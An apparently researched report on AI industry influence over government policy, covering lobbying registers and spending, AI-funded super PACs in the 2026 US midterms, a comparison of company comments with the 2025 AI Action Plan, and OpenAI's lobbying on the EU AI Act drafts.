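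*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, uses committee reports and no interviews, citing the difficulty of recruiting state officials. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes six Senate hearings on AI by coding short passages of testimony for how industry describes the technology and the public interest. This is a sensible way to study agenda-setting, since anyone can reread the transcripts and disagree, but it cannot show whether a senator took an idea from a witness or already held it.

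### What to look for in records and drafts

Interviewees report what they believe, and some of it is second-hand. An executive at an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. This is close to the 78% published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which Wei and colleagues cite for the figure. Two experts separately brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who lobbied for the AI company Mistral over the AI Act, but Bloomberg had already covered the story, so both may have read about it in the news.

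Reporters have a different bias. They write about conflict, so they are likely to miss a company quietly supplying a definition to an official who welcomes it. Neither Wei nor Birhane and their colleagues compared successive drafts of a rule, so neither study can show that a company changed a text. Interviews could help with that if the interviewer asked the people who drafted a particular clause about it and checked their answers against dated drafts.

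The studies do provide a list of channels to check, and most of them can leave a trace.

| Channel | Where a trace might be |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Company proposals that predate a government's first paper and share its terms |
| Advocacy | Meeting registers, lobbying disclosures, letters and suggested amendments |
| Academic capture | Funding and past employers of the experts whom officials cite or appoint |
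| Information management | What a company told officials, compared with what tests, leaks or lawsuits later revealed |
| Status | Guest lists, witness lists and the seating at summits |
| Media capture | Sponsorship notices and the ownership of news outlets |
| Revolving door | Job histories, compared with the dates of drafts |

The easiest channel to document is advocacy. Agenda-setting, which interviewees named most often, is among the hardest.

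### Proposed remedies

Wei and colleagues mainly want governments to depend less on AI companies. They recommend more money for technical staff in government, including at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement standards. They also want academics and auditors to have funding and computing power from outside industry. They say policymakers should hear from groups outside industry before writing a first draft, and ethics offices should learn enough about AI to judge conflicts of interest. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure rules alone would be enough.

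More expertise will not always produce stricter rules. The former staffer thought technical staff in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could mean that the staff had absorbed the industry's views or had spotted a bad clause. Companies already pay for some technical posts in government, so it matters who funds new ones.

Drawing on tobacco control, Birhane and colleagues favour binding rules for dealings between officials and companies, and declarations of conflicts of interest by people who help make rules. They also support independent audits, investigative journalism, lawsuits and public campaigns, though they concede that campaigners against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short.

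## Lobbying registers, meeting records and election money

Direct advocacy leaves more records than any other channel of influence because many governments require companies or officials to report it. How much researchers can learn from those records depends on each country's disclosure laws.

### What companies have to disclose

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. Both then report every quarter. The company reports its total lobbying spending, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, its lobbyists' names, and the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. It does not have to name the officials, give the dates of meetings, describe what it asked for or report how much it spent on each subject.

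The Act counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive who dines with the president will rarely be named in the filings. Testimony, public comments on proposed regulations and conversations with most career civil servants do not count as lobbying contacts. A lab could discuss testing methods with federal engineers for months without reporting the discussions. States keep their own registers for lobbying of their legislatures.

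No law obliges a company to join the EU's Transparency Register, but commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of Commission departments are supposed to meet only lobbyists who have joined. Registered companies estimate their annual lobbying costs within a band and list the EU proposals they are trying to influence. The Commission also publishes these officials' meetings with lobbyists, and in 2025 it began publishing those of its other managers. Members of the European Parliament publish theirs too. Each entry gives a date, an organisation and a subject, so the EU lists show who met whom better than the American filings do. They mostly omit the junior officials who draft clauses, and the national governments that negotiate in the Council follow their own rules.

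Every quarter, British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a brief phrase about the purpose of each. Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who approach ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients, so a lab's own policy staff never appear on it.

All three systems can help show that a company had contact with officials between two drafts of a rule, but they rarely reveal what it asked for.

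### The American totals

The political reform group Issue One added up the filings for 2025, and Raw Story and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* reports its figures. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarises the Financial Times' figures for four of the companies in the first half of 2026.

| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
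|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $16.62 million | about $6.5 million (Google) |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $5 million |
| Nvidia | almost $5 million | $1.25 million (April to June only) |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | less than $3.53 million | $3.53 million |

The Anthropic figure for 2025 is an upper limit, because the company spent less in all of 2025 than in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The two Alphabet figures may not be comparable, because Issue One's total is for Alphabet and the Financial Times' is for Google.

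Nearly all the growth in lobbying spending is at the newer companies and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying (Washington Examiner, *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024 and Nvidia only about $0.6 million. Microsoft's spending hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, while Alphabet's rose by 12%. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), compared with $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*).

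The most quoted figure for that latest quarter comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI in that quarter, which total $4.42 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reported income to the companies' reported spending. That would count some money twice, because a company's own total should already include its payments to outside firms. Both sets of numbers show spending rising, but $7.5 million is safer as an upper estimate.

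### What the filings list

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its lobbying subjects. Its lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. According to Stan, both Anthropic and OpenAI also lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement.

These headings don't show a company's position. Anthropic lobbies for tighter export controls on advanced chips, but in June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic therefore had reason to ask for both tighter and looser controls in the same three months, under the single heading "export controls".

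Lobbying spending is also not broken down by subject. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta lobbied on misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's online safety as well as AI (Axios, 2025), so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its $26 million went on AI rules. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, but this industry-wide total has the same limitation, because a contract that covers AI and nine other subjects does not list a price for each.

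Head counts avoid this difficulty but have others. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, who worked on AI at least once in 2025. Software and services companies accounted for only 30% of them. The rest came from industries such as health care, media, finance and defence, whose interests in an AI law can be quite different from an AI lab's. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 88 lobbyists for Alphabet and 86 for Meta in the first quarter of 2026. Thirty people worked for firms that represented two or more of the six companies it studied.

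### Europe and Latin America

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the technology industry's entries in the EU register in 2025 and found lobbying spending of about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers lobbying on every digital law and relies on the companies' own estimates of their costs. The meeting lists are more useful for AI specifically. Corporate Europe Observatory used them to calculate that industry accounted for 78% of AI meetings in 2023. That share is lopsided, but officials writing rules for companies have to talk to companies, and the lists do not show how many groups asked for a meeting and failed to get one.

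Elsewhere journalists have had to compile the record themselves. In *The Invisible Hand of Big Tech*, the Latin American investigative centre CLIP and its partners in other countries found nearly 3,000 lobbying actions by technology companies between 2012 and 2025. The count starts a decade before ChatGPT and is not limited to AI. It also depends on what each government releases, so a country with good records will seem to have more lobbying than one that keeps none. It is most useful as an index, because a reporter or researcher can take a single entry and check which draft rules were under discussion that month.

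### Small sums

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, or about two cents for every hundred dollars of revenue. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti*. About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, a figure that Nolan (2026) also gives in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which leaves a little over $16 billion for the first half.

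In the 1970s Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics if political favours are worth so much, a question economists call Tullock's puzzle. Perhaps the money buys very little, or perhaps a little is enough because officials' attention is scarce and a company gets it by being well informed, being famous or having a product that the government needs. Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying is a way of helping allied legislators fits the second explanation, since one good analyst may be more useful to a senator's office than a much larger advertising budget. The spending totals are compatible with both explanations. They don't even show which companies have more influence. Meta outspends Anthropic several times over, but that doesn't mean it has several times the influence on AI rules.

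### Which comes first, the money or the rule

Companies tend to spend more on lobbying when a government threatens them, so a simple comparison of spending and policy can be badly misleading. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later. In that later quarter, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Its spending rose again in the next quarter, which ended with the export controls on its models. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic hired lobbyists because it was in trouble, but a simple comparison would suggest that its lobbying backfired.

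Nvidia increased its lobbying spending nearly eightfold in 2025. That year, the Trump administration banned sales of some of its chips to China, relaxed the ban in July and lifted it in December. The lobbying seems to have worked, but the threat to Nvidia's sales was also a reason to spend more, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was talking directly to Trump, which spending totals don't capture.

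Company growth also makes it harder to tell why lobbying rises. The Washington Examiner found that Anthropic had raised its lobbying in every quarter but one since the end of 2023, whether its relations with the government were good or bad. A fast-growing company would hire more lobbyists anyway, as it hires more staff of every kind. There is also more to lobby about, since members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills, about half of them aimed at harms, according to a tally that POGO cites. Separating these causes would require a company whose lobbying changed for a reason unrelated to policy, and with only a handful of labs, such a case may never occur.

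### Inaugural and election money

Political donations are much larger than lobbying budgets. They began after the 2024 election, when companies and executives gave to the committee that paid for Trump's inauguration. Altman gave $1 million of his own money, and Google and Meta gave $1 million each. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's investments in the new administration produced clear "returns" in policy. The timing weakens at least one example. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but the Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, months before the donations. The gifts may still have made officials more willing to listen to donors on later decisions.

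According to the Campaign Legal Center, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups for the 2026 midterms. Most of the visible spending went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, while nonprofit groups usually don't have to, although some of the largest gifts became public anyway. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the three camps that formed and their results.

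| Group | Main donors | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stronger safeguards and binding rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
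| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its gifts on elections. Calling Public First's candidates "Anthropic-funded" is therefore a little imprecise, though a group with $40 million for other work can more easily direct its other donors' money to campaigns. Meta set up its own super PACs, "Meta California" and the "American Technology Excellence Project", and pledged tens of millions of dollars to them, according to Issue One.

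Estimates of how much the groups spent differ. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while Gage uses another that had reached $72.3 million by 6 November. Both figures are far below $180 million, partly because groups kept money back, with Leading the Future still holding more than $20 million. Some of the money is also hard to trace. According to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

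### One primary in New York

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Bores's defeat looks like a victory for the industry's opponents of state rules, and it is the strongest case for saying that AI money decided a race. But Bores had the larger sum on his side, and the seat went to Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The groups became more cautious afterwards. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

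### Why win rates mislead

An interest group can build a high win rate by giving to candidates who are certain to win. The best-documented example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and a model for the AI groups. An industry newsletter credited it with backing the winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split the list and found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future, one of the AI groups, also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate in South Carolina's Senate contest, who lost.

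A record of defeating candidates can also mislead, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in 2026 and most of the candidates the third camp opposed were Republicans. Its 11 successes count Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both of its groups opposed him. Public First's results split by party just as one would expect if its money had made no difference. *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026), which measures every group in the same way, found that 44% of all outside money in the general election had backed winners. The share was 3% for SLF PAC, the main fund for Republican Senate candidates, and 100% for its Democratic counterpart.

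The votes were not a clear verdict on AI either. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but larger shares named corruption, the cost of living and other matters. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters may not have known that the advertisements they saw came from an AI group. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online campaigns, including one advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

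Election money could still affect AI rules without electing anyone. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described how Leading the Future and its allies wanted to punish legislators who pushed state AI laws. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent against a colleague may decide to sponsor something else. White attributes much of the crypto groups' power in Congress to this kind of fear, and thinks that their losses have reduced it. Researchers could look for a similar effect on AI policy by comparing the bills of legislators in competitive seats before and after June 2026, to see whether sponsors withdrew or softened them. Even then, a sponsor who acted out of fear would have good reason to give another explanation.

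## Public comments and company proposals compared with final policy

A company's dated letters to government consultations show what it asked for, which lobbying registers rarely do, so a researcher can check each request against the policy that follows.

The researcher collects the company's letters, splits each one into requests and gives each request a mark, such as adopted, partly adopted or rejected. Requests that were already government policy before the company wrote need their own mark, because otherwise the company gets credit for old decisions. The marks add up to the company's preference attainment.

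### What commenters send to regulators

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence that commenters give to US federal agencies. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for consultations that mentioned AI and got 208 results. They kept 40, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These had drawn 13,698 comments.

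The analysis covered 2,664 comments. It excluded 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, about 80% of them from individuals, as well as attachments, files without readable text and near-identical letters from organised campaigns.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then extracted the sources that each comment cited. The researchers tested it on 101 comments that they had marked up by hand. About 80% of the citations it returned were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those marked by hand. The researchers sorted the 26,540 sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Websites made up more than half.

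A business comment of average length cited about four sources. In comments of the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many, universities 2.4 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work. If so, a company's own letter contains only part of the evidence its side has sent.

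Tran and colleagues also counted self-citations, where commenters cite work from their own organisation. Just 38 commenters made 55% of the 3,817 self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite themselves, but 64% of the research they cited from their own organisations had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. That comparison is based on only 117 business citations, and they present it as a lead for further study.

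Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone allow "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by sending regulators more technical material than others can. The counts support this conclusion. The evidence is thinner for their description of businesses as "issue advocates" who narrow the choices in front of officials. A company's most useful contribution may be its own engineering experience, which it can describe without citing anything, and a link to a news story counts as much as a link to a safety study. The business group also includes firms of every kind. Even if six frontier labs had each commented on all 40 consultations, they would account for only 240 of the 709 business comments. One of the statistical models is also listed with 26 consultations instead of 40.

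The study measures the evidence that commenters supplied but not whether it affected policy. Many of the consultations have not led to any regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to test.

### Whether agencies act on comments

Research on other subjects has tested the effect of public comments by comparing proposed regulations with the final versions. The earliest studies found little evidence that industry had more influence than others, according to Tran and colleagues' review. Later studies with more data contradicted this. Research by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, who published *A Bias Towards Business?* in 2006, and their colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments. Well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate influence on final rules.

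In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Alexander Love found that when agencies cited a public comment, they made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom over policy.

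Both findings can be true, since businesses could still do better than others in the third of cases where the text did change. But Love's result suggests that the number of times a government mentions a company may not reflect the company's influence, because a mention shows only that officials dealt with its letter. Other recent studies that used computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found weak links at best between what commenters requested and what they got. A survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency suggests that letters have a better chance if they contain data and technical recommendations, which the officials said they valued.

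These studies mostly concern regulations with a published draft. Much federal consultation on AI has been through requests for information, which agencies issue before any draft exists. At that stage, officials have more freedom to take up a company's idea, and researchers have less to compare it with.

### Three letters about the AI Action Plan

The best-known request of this kind came in February 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered his advisers to write. It received 8,755 comments by the 15 March deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Anthropic (2025) responded on 6 March and OpenAI (2025) on 13 March, the same date as Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025).

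The White House published the 28-page plan on 23 July. The plan is not binding and only recommends actions to federal agencies (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, 2025). "Adopted" in the table below therefore means that the administration recommended something, not that an agency has done it. "Rejected" covers requests that the administration left out or decided against. The text of the plan comes from an unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

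| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal law to override state rules on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Agencies weigh a state's AI rules when awarding funds; no state law loses force | Partly adopted |
| Protection for training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | Nothing | Rejected |
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | All three | Exemptions from environmental review, federal land, grid upgrades | Already government policy |
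| A target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | No target | Rejected |
| Federal testing of powerful models for security risks | All three | Testing through the Commerce Department's existing centre | Already government policy |
| Export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | Anthropic | Support for export controls in general; the government had just dropped its controls on the H20 | Rejected |
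| Promotion of American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google | A programme to export packages of chips, models and software | Adopted |
| AI tools for federal staff | All three | Access to language models for all staff whose work could benefit | Adopted |
| Quicker security approval for AI products sold to agencies | OpenAI, Google | No new approval route | Rejected |
| Sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | All three | A new centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Partly adopted |
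| A common standard for what labs disclose | Anthropic | Nothing | Rejected |
| Resistance to foreign rules that burden American AI firms | OpenAI, Google | Opposition to "burdensome regulations" in international bodies | Already government policy |

OpenAI and Google each made nine of these requests. On a generous count, which includes partial successes and existing policy, each got seven. On a strict count, which includes only new and complete adoptions, each got two. Anthropic got four of its seven requests on the generous count and one on the strict count. Both the scoring and the way the letters are divided into requests are debatable. For example, Anthropic's section on energy separately mentions permits, transmission lines and federal land, and counting each as its own request would raise its generous score.

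Some of the agreement arose because the companies were following the government. OpenAI opened its letter with a quotation from Trump's executive order, and both OpenAI and Google quoted Vice President JD Vance's February speech in Paris. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reported that Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" in that speech, so the idea of opposing foreign regulation was not new to the White House.

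Similar wording is weak evidence that a company influenced the policy. OpenAI suggested "categorical exclusions" from environmental review, and the plan uses the same phrase, but it is the standard legal term. The administration had also already changed the environmental review rules at almost every relevant agency. Both texts mention electricians and heating and ventilation technicians, but any data centre project would need them.

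The "already government policy" mark can hide a company's success in defending an existing policy. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which the previous government had set up. The institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a prominent role in the plan. Its survival was not certain in March 2025, so the companies' support may have mattered, but a table like this one does not count it as influence.

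The companies wanted different things. Anthropic called for a common standard of disclosure, while Google urged the government to oppose broad disclosure mandates. On exports, Anthropic wanted to reduce the number of advanced chips that some countries could buy without review, and Google complained that the existing rule burdened American cloud companies. Almost any outcome would therefore have matched what one of them wanted. The plan also contains recommendations that none of the three requested, including that agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". TIME reported that Trump issued an executive order on that subject alongside the plan, and two others on data centre permits and AI exports. The orders required action that the plan by itself only recommended.

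Anthropic described a closer match between its proposals and the plan than the table shows. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day as the plan, the company wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" its response. For example, it said the plan tasks the White House budget office with addressing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to AI adoption. That wording comes from Anthropic's letter. The plan's section on government adoption gives the budget office narrower tasks, such as convening a group of agencies to run pilot projects. Anthropic also praised the plan's support for research into how AI models work internally, which it had not asked for in March. However, it objected to the decision on the H20 chip and the lack of a transparency standard.

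The H20 decision also shows how much the marking of a request as adopted can depend on when the texts are compared. The government restricted sales of the chip to China in the spring of 2025, after Anthropic's letter, and reversed the restriction in July, shortly before the plan came out. A researcher who compared the texts in May would have marked the request as adopted.

For OpenAI and Google, the plan's biggest omission was copyright. OpenAI had argued that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not. Opponents also wrote in. The campaign letters that Tran and colleagues set aside include near-identical ones from an animation artist and a small business owner, both attacking the two companies' "recent demand" for copyright exceptions. It is unclear whether the plan omitted copyright because opponents were persuasive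 or because the White House preferred to leave the question to the courts, which were already hearing cases on it.

### State laws and threat sharing, request by request

The four questions from the discussion of proof can take two of these rows further.

OpenAI and Google put their requests about state laws on record four months before the plan came out. OpenAI proposed that companies joining a voluntary federal testing scheme get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, and noted that this would need an act of Congress. Google asked the administration to support preemption for frontier models. No earlier draft of the plan is public, so the final text cannot be compared with one, but it differs noticeably from both requests. Under the plan, agencies are to limit funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective. This covers a much wider range of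 state rules than the companies had named, but leaves all of them in force. The plan also includes a promise, which neither company had sought, not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

The companies were also in contact with the administration. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Fox Business that it had been "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Other causes can't be ruled out. Just Security found that federal preemption was a recurring theme in submissions from companies, think tanks and trade groups, and members of Congress had been pushing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The companies may have strengthened a view that officials already held, but they did not get the law they wanted.

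The threat-sharing request looks like a more promising case of company influence, because it had a distinctive form. Anthropic asked for channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies, modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that other critical industries use to exchange warnings. After that request, in July, the White House recommended an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" run by the Department of Homeland Security. But officials already knew that model well, and the recommended centre would share warnings across critical infrastructure sectors, with no mention of a channel between the labs and the intelligence agencies. OpenAI and Google had also asked for more threat sharing.

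Anthropic sent its letter to the office that was collecting ideas for the plan. The letter could therefore have influenced the plan, but this does not show that it did. The letters from OpenAI and Google both include a statement that the government may reuse their contents without attribution, so the plan could copy a sentence from them without credit. If an internal draft from before 6 March already included the centre, Anthropic's letter cannot have been its source.

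The plan recommended asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote to the same White House office again, welcoming the plan and adding requests for 2026 and beyond. A comparison that stops in July misses anything the companies won later through the agencies.

### Larger comparisons

Twelve requests from three companies are too few to support a general conclusion. The obvious improvement is to code more letters, which several researchers have begun to do. Tran and colleagues' review includes a 2024 study of what companies and other groups wanted from AI regulation in the EU, and a 2026 study that maps opinions in AI submissions to the US government. Most of this work describes the commenters and their positions but does not compare those positions with the outcome. That comparison is harder in AI because few consultations have ended in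 a binding text.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), by a group based at Harvard, presents a method for scoring policy texts by how strongly they emphasise each of five goals: safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The method works for any country, so a researcher could score a government's draft, its final policy and the companies' letters on the same scale, and see whether the policy moved towards the letters. The scores would not reveal a changed definition or start date, however, because a single clause barely alters a document's emphasis. Carvão and colleagues warn that commercial language models give different results depending on the model and the wording of the prompt, so a researcher using one on thousands of letters would need to check a sample by hand, as Tran and colleagues did.

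Copyright would be a good subject for a comparison between countries. OpenAI's letter criticises the EU for letting rights holders opt out of AI training, and Britain for preferring a similar scheme. The letter therefore records OpenAI's position on three jurisdictions, which started from different laws.

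## The drafting of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Most drafts of the EU AI Act from 2021 to 2024 are public, whereas the White House has published no draft of its AI Action Plan. Journalists and campaign groups also obtained many company letters through freedom of information requests.

### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Its officials adapted EU product safety law, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), and sorted AI systems by intended use. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put its strictest requirements, including documentation and human oversight, on high-risk systems. Most of these were systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III under eight headings, such as education, employment and policing. Article 52 required chatbot providers to tell people that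 they were talking to a machine. Most other AI had no new duties. The final law kept these four levels (prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk).

The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems according to their "intended purpose". It had no rule for language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which have no single purpose, since one customer may use the model to write poems and another to screen job applicants. If a company turned the model into a hiring tool, that company had to meet the high-risk requirements, and the model's developer did not. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces the gap to a Commission white paper of February 2020, which judged risk by sector and intended use and was written with the kinds of AI then spreading in mind. Companies that later argued for regulating uses were therefore defending the Commission's original approach.

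Some early objections to that design came from outside industry. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act would put the whole burden on the businesses using them, and that small firms might find compliance impossible. Mozilla's *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI* (2022) proposed sharing the duties between a model's developer and the companies that adapt it.

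### The Council's drafts and OpenAI's white paper

The Council of national governments wrote the first rules on general-purpose systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating six-month chair, proposed that such systems should not fall under the Act "by themselves only". France took over in January 2022, and its draft of 15 June instead applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. Article 4c exempted a provider that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

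Parliament's draft report of April 2022 also proposed adding to the high-risk list any system that generates text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", along with systems that generate some kinds of realistic audio and video.

OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels that June. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, quoted in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), the three visitors "were concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk systems". A Commission source told Perrigo the visitors had not said what good regulation would look like.

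In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper that began with the high-risk label. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself". It also objected that, under the last part of Article 4c, a provider that studied how people might misuse its model would acquire "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse and so lose its exemption from the high-risk class, while a provider that never looked would keep it. OpenAI proposed to exempt providers that ban high-risk uses, periodically assess the chance of misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The criticism was sound, but the proposal was also a way of keeping OpenAI's own models out of the high-risk class, since the company believed it already met those conditions.

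OpenAI's second request was to drop Parliament's clause on human-like text. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E can both produce such content, so the clause could have made them high-risk regardless of their use. OpenAI suggested relying instead on the transparency rule in Article 52, amended if necessary, and mentioned watermarks as one way for providers to comply.

Third, OpenAI wanted exemptions for minor uses in education and hiring. The Commission's high-risk list covered AI for "advertising vacancies", which might include using GPT-3 to draft job descriptions, and AI for "assessing students", which might include using it to draft exam questions. The company agreed that a system that makes hiring decisions should be high-risk, and proposed new wording for both categories.

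A fourth request from OpenAI drew less notice. The Commission's draft required providers to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements, after any "substantial modification". OpenAI asked for an exception for changes that make a system safer, provided that the company undid any that turned out to cause harm.

When TIME published the white paper in June 2023, OpenAI replied that it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." and had commented on the draft from its experience of deploying GPT-3. The reply fits the Commission source's complaint that the company had brought no proposals to the June meeting. It explains why OpenAI wrote the paper, but not whose interests the advice served. Access Now's Daniel Leufer, who read the paper for TIME, summarized its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

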